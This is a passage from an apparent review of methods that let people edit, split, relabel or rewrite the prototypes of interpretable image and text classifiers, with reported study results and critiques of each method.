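| DenseNet-121 (10) | 79.6 | 54.7 | 80.4 | 66.2 | 89.4 |
| DenseNet-161 (10) | 79.8 | 62.8 | 79.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |

Average activation precision rose from 73.2% to 86.8%, and retraining did not undo the improvement. Accuracy rose by 0.8 to 2.0 points in five of the six networks and fell by 0.3 points in DenseNet-161, a drop within the variation between runs. On cars, all six networks improved. Li and colleagues did not compare these networks with ones that were only trained for longer, so extra training may account for some of the gain.

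The repair's success depends on the quality of the reward model. The repair raised the combined accuracy of the six bird networks from 82.9% to 84.4%. But when Li and colleagues trained the reward model on only 100 ratings, it ranked 69.5% of pairs correctly, and the repaired networks' accuracy fell to 77.7%. The repair needed about 300 ratings to stop lowering accuracy.

Li and colleagues also report that the average reward rose from 0.47 to 0.60. This is weak evidence of better prototypes, because R3 chose the prototypes for their rewards. A program that tries random patches until one passes a threshold will pick some that the reward model scores too highly. Activation precision is a more independent measure, but it is close to the overlap with the bird, which is mainly what the workers were rating. A better test would be to have new people rate the repaired prototypes, which Li and colleagues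 do not report doing.

The ratings also miss some faults. Each worker judged one photograph at a time, so the reward can't detect a prototype that matches a head in one photograph and a wing in the next. Duplicates remained too, since several prototypes with high rewards could match the same part of the bird.

### Splitting a prototype in two

A prototype that responds to two different things may still help the network, so splitting it can be preferable to deleting it. *Personalized Interpretability* introduced YoursProtoP, which splits such prototypes in a PIP-Net, where each prototype is a channel of the backbone.

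The user looks at the patches that activate the prototype most and labels each one as concept A, concept B or something else. The program then copies the channel and trains only the original and the copy, with the rest of the backbone frozen. The loss is

- −ln(share of the original channel) on patches of concept A
- −ln(share of the copy) on patches of concept B
- a penalty on both shares, wherever they exceed about 0.1, on patches that strongly activate other prototypes

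The two channels go through the same softmax, so raising one channel's share tends to lower the other's. Copying a channel does little harm by itself. If the original had a share of 0.9 in some cell, it and the copy would each get about 0.47, for a total of about 0.95. After the split, the program gives the two channels new class weights and trains those weights for one pass through the data.

A PIP-Net can have hundreds of channels, so the program also suggests which ones to split. It looks for channels whose top patches contain two separate groups, each with at least two patches that all resemble one another. It puts the channels whose groups are least alike at the top of the list.

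When *Personalized Interpretability* used these groups to split ten prototypes of a bird network automatically, average purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. Purity is the share of a prototype's top patches that show its most common body part. On computer-generated birds, however, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so it seems wise to split only the worst prototypes.

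The user study had three phases and 54 participants, 18 each for birds, cars and pets. In the first phase, participants saw the ten prototypes that the program ranked as most inconsistent and decided whether they could divide each one's patches into two distinct groups. In the second, they labelled the patches of the prototypes they could divide, and the program split those prototypes while they worked. In the third, they compared each new prototype with the original and chose the more consistent of the two.

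| | Birds | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypes judged inconsistent (%) | 91.7 | 86.1 | 70.6 |
| New prototypes judged more consistent (%) | 88.3 | 84.2 | 80.4 |
| Agreement on labels between participants (%) | 89 | 87 | 50 |
| Agreement on labels with the program (%) | 92 | 78 | 54 |
| Average time (minutes:seconds) | 6:09 | 9:45 | 7:58 |

People could do the task quickly, and for birds and cars they mostly agreed on what the two concepts were. Agreement was low for pets, possibly because some prototypes mix more than two concepts, which YoursProtoP can't separate in one step.

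The judgements in the third phase are less convincing. Participants were told that the new pictures came from their own classification, which may have encouraged them to approve of the result. They also saw only prototypes that the program had flagged, so the study doesn't show whether they would have split good prototypes too. It measured whether the prototypes looked more consistent, but not whether people could better predict the network's decisions.

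Splitting could also make deletion more precise. If one half of a split prototype showed branches and the other showed heads, a user could set the branch half's weights to zero and keep the head half. *Personalized Interpretability* doesn't test this.

### Correcting what a prototype means

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) combines prototype networks with concept bottleneck models. In most prototype networks, the prototypes have no names, so a person sees a picture and a list of weights but has to guess what the picture stands for. Concept bottleneck models use named concepts, such as "blond hair", but a user can't see what the network classifies as blond hair.

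The network first cuts the image into parts with a segmentation model. It matches each part to its prototypes and gives the part the concepts of the matching prototype, or the average of their concepts if several match. It then predicts the class from these concepts alone. A table lists every prototype's picture next to its concepts, so a person can look for rows that are wrong.

The network calculates each prototype's vector from its picture, so the prototype can't contain information that the picture lacks. It may still contain information that a person overlooks, such as the JPEG artefacts.

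The table makes several kinds of edit possible:

- Relabelling changes the concepts in a prototype's row, which affects every later image that matches the prototype.
- Removing a prototype forces the parts that matched it to match others.
- Adding a prototype requires only a picture, from which the network computes the vector and the concepts.
- Overriding a match affects a single input. The user can tell the network that a part matches a certain prototype, or that it doesn't match one.

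Colamonaco and colleagues tested relabelling and removal on pairs of coloured handwritten digits, where the concepts are the digits and the task is to add them. They mislabelled 30% of the 3s in the training data as 1s and 30% of the 4s as 8s. Some prototypes then showed one digit but had the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. The difference between the two repairs is too small to mean much, given the variation across three training runs. Without label noise, the network reached 99.2%, so a few edits to a table of 30 prototypes recovered most of the lost accuracy.

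This is close to the easiest case for a human editor, since anyone can tell a 3 from a 1. Relabelling also helps only when the picture is right and the label is wrong. A prototype showing a tumour beside a ruler could have the correct label and still respond to the ruler.

Colamonaco and colleagues tested an edit in which a user corrects one concept for one image and the network then ignores every prototype that contradicts the correction. This can correct other concepts at the same time. On birds, it raised accuracy more than changing one concept at a time, because many bird features occur together. On faces, where the concepts are less closely related, it did slightly worse than changing one concept at a time. They did not directly test the related edits of adding prototypes or overriding matches.

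The bird version also differs greatly from ProtoPNet, whose prototypes represent parts of images. It treated each photograph as a single part, and its prototypes were feature vectors from another network instead of pictures. It identified the species in 63.4% of test photographs, compared with 64.5% for an ordinary network trained on the same features.

### Writing a prototype in words

Replacements are easier to supply for text, because a person can type a sentence. *Interpretable and Steerable Sequence Learning via Prototypes* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ProSeNet, which classifies sequences such as restaurant reviews, heartbeats and the fault records of cars. It turns each sequence into a single vector and compares the vector with its prototypes. If d is the squared distance to a prototype, the similarity is e^(−d), which is 1 for an exact match and approaches 0 as the distance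 grows. In one example, a review praises the pizza but complains about slow service. A prototype about good food and bad service contributes 0.69 × 2.1 points (similarity × weight) to "negative", and one about slow service contributes 0.30 × 1.1, for a total of 1.78.

Users can create, revise or delete prototypes, and the network then continues training with the text of the user's prototypes fixed. Each prototype's vector can still change, because the network encodes the text again whenever training changes the sentence encoder. This avoids a problem in ProtoPNet, where a stored prototype no longer equals the encoding of its source patch once the backbone has changed.

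Ming and colleagues tested these edits on a network with 80 prototypes for short restaurant reviews. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a review and chose which of three prototypes expressed the most similar sentiment, or chose none. One of the three was the network's best match, which was also the workers' most popular choice 61.8% of the time. The researchers then examined the questions on which the network and the workers had disagreed. They deleted 5 prototypes whose closest reviews expressed mixed sentiments. Another 13 had consistent closest reviews but were poor examples of them, so the researchers replaced these prototypes with better ones.

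In a second round, agreement rose to 68.2%, while the classifier's accuracy barely changed. This is limited evidence of improvement, because each round had 70 questions and the rise amounts to about four more answers. Individual workers also agreed with the most popular choice slightly more often in the second round (69.8% against 66.7%), which could mean that the questions had become easier, though better prototypes could be the reason.

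Friedrich, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Interactively Providing Explanations for Transformer Language Models*, added a layer of ten prototypes to several language models. Their interactive version, iProto-TREX, lets users remove, add or replace a prototype and then refits the last layer. A user who dislikes a prototype but has no replacement in mind can ask the network to learn a new one while the others stay fixed. She can also shorten a long prototype, as long as the short version keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. (Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and is 1 when they are the same.)

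Users who are unsure about a replacement can also suggest a sentence and set a certainty between 0 and 1. Training then pulls the prototype towards the sentence until their similarity reaches that value. In an example from Friedrich and colleagues, the prototype was a rambling complaint about customer service, and the user suggested "They offer a bad service." At a certainty of 0.5, the suggestion had no effect, because any two clearly negative reviews were already more similar than that. At 0.9, training replaced the prototype with a different review from the training data, and at 1 it replaced it with the user's sentence.

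None of the edits changed accuracy much, from 93.64% before to between 93.61% and 93.81% after. Friedrich and colleagues also refitted the last layer without any edit, which left accuracy at 93.64%, so the small gains did not come from refitting alone. But they demonstrated the edits on a single prototype and did not ask users whether the new explanations were better.

The effect at a certainty of 0.5 suggests why the edits did so little harm. If all negative reviews lie close together, almost any complaint will work as a prototype of "negative". Users can then choose a sentence they find clear without changing much about how the network decides, but that sentence may reveal little about why the network reached its decision. For example, "They offer a bad service" could be shown as the explanation for classifying a review about cold food as negative.

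The prototypes do affect the decision, however. Friedrich and colleagues removed the highest-scoring prototype for each test film review and measured accuracy again. Accuracy fell from 80.1% to 69.7% in a version that compares whole sentences, and from 84.6% to 49.9%, about chance, in one that compares groups of words. In the second version, the text shown for each prototype only approximates it, because projecting prototypes onto real text did not work well.

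### When a useful feature looks odd

Each of these methods gives people's judgement more influence over the network, and people can be wrong about what is useful. Li and colleagues concede that a reward based on ratings could penalize confusing-looking features, such as texture and contrast, that a network may learn because they help it classify. The fetal ultrasound study raised the same possibility when clinicians could not make sense of some regions the network had matched.

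The bird results suggest that the loss of accuracy can be small. R3 changed hundreds of prototypes to suit people's ratings, and most of the networks became more accurate. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy and interpretability don't conflict in the long run. The temporary fall to 50.4% is no evidence against this view, since any large change to the prototypes would disrupt a network whose other parts had not yet adapted.

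But birds are a favourable case for human ratings, because people already identify species by parts they can see and name, and the workers only had to recognize a bird, not know its species. In medicine, a network might detect a real sign of disease that no doctor has learned to look for. Doctors' ratings would then remove the feature that made the network useful.

The repaired networks may still use the odd features and merely display them differently. The reward model takes a photograph and an enlarged heat map as input, so it rewards a match that peaks on the bird, but a latent patch there can still carry information about the background. Retraining could restore accuracy by encoding the same background information in patches that people like. Li and colleagues' results can't rule this out. Pasting the birds onto other backgrounds, or blacking out the highlighted pixels, would test it.

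A rating from 1 to 5 combines two different complaints, that a prototype is hard to understand and that it responds to a pattern that won't hold outside the training data. Splitting the prototype or showing more examples of it may be enough to deal with the first. Before changing anything, a user can check for the second by setting the prototype's weights to zero and measuring accuracy on images where the suspected confounder no longer goes with the class. If accuracy falls there too, the prototype probably carries useful information, and it makes sense to keep it and mark it as unexplained.

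Even well-founded preferences about prototypes can differ between people. The participants who split the pet prototypes agreed on only half of the labels, so a network edited to suit one of them might confuse another. Colamonaco and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same edits to deliberately bias a model. A record of who changed which prototype, and why, would at least let later reviewers question the change.
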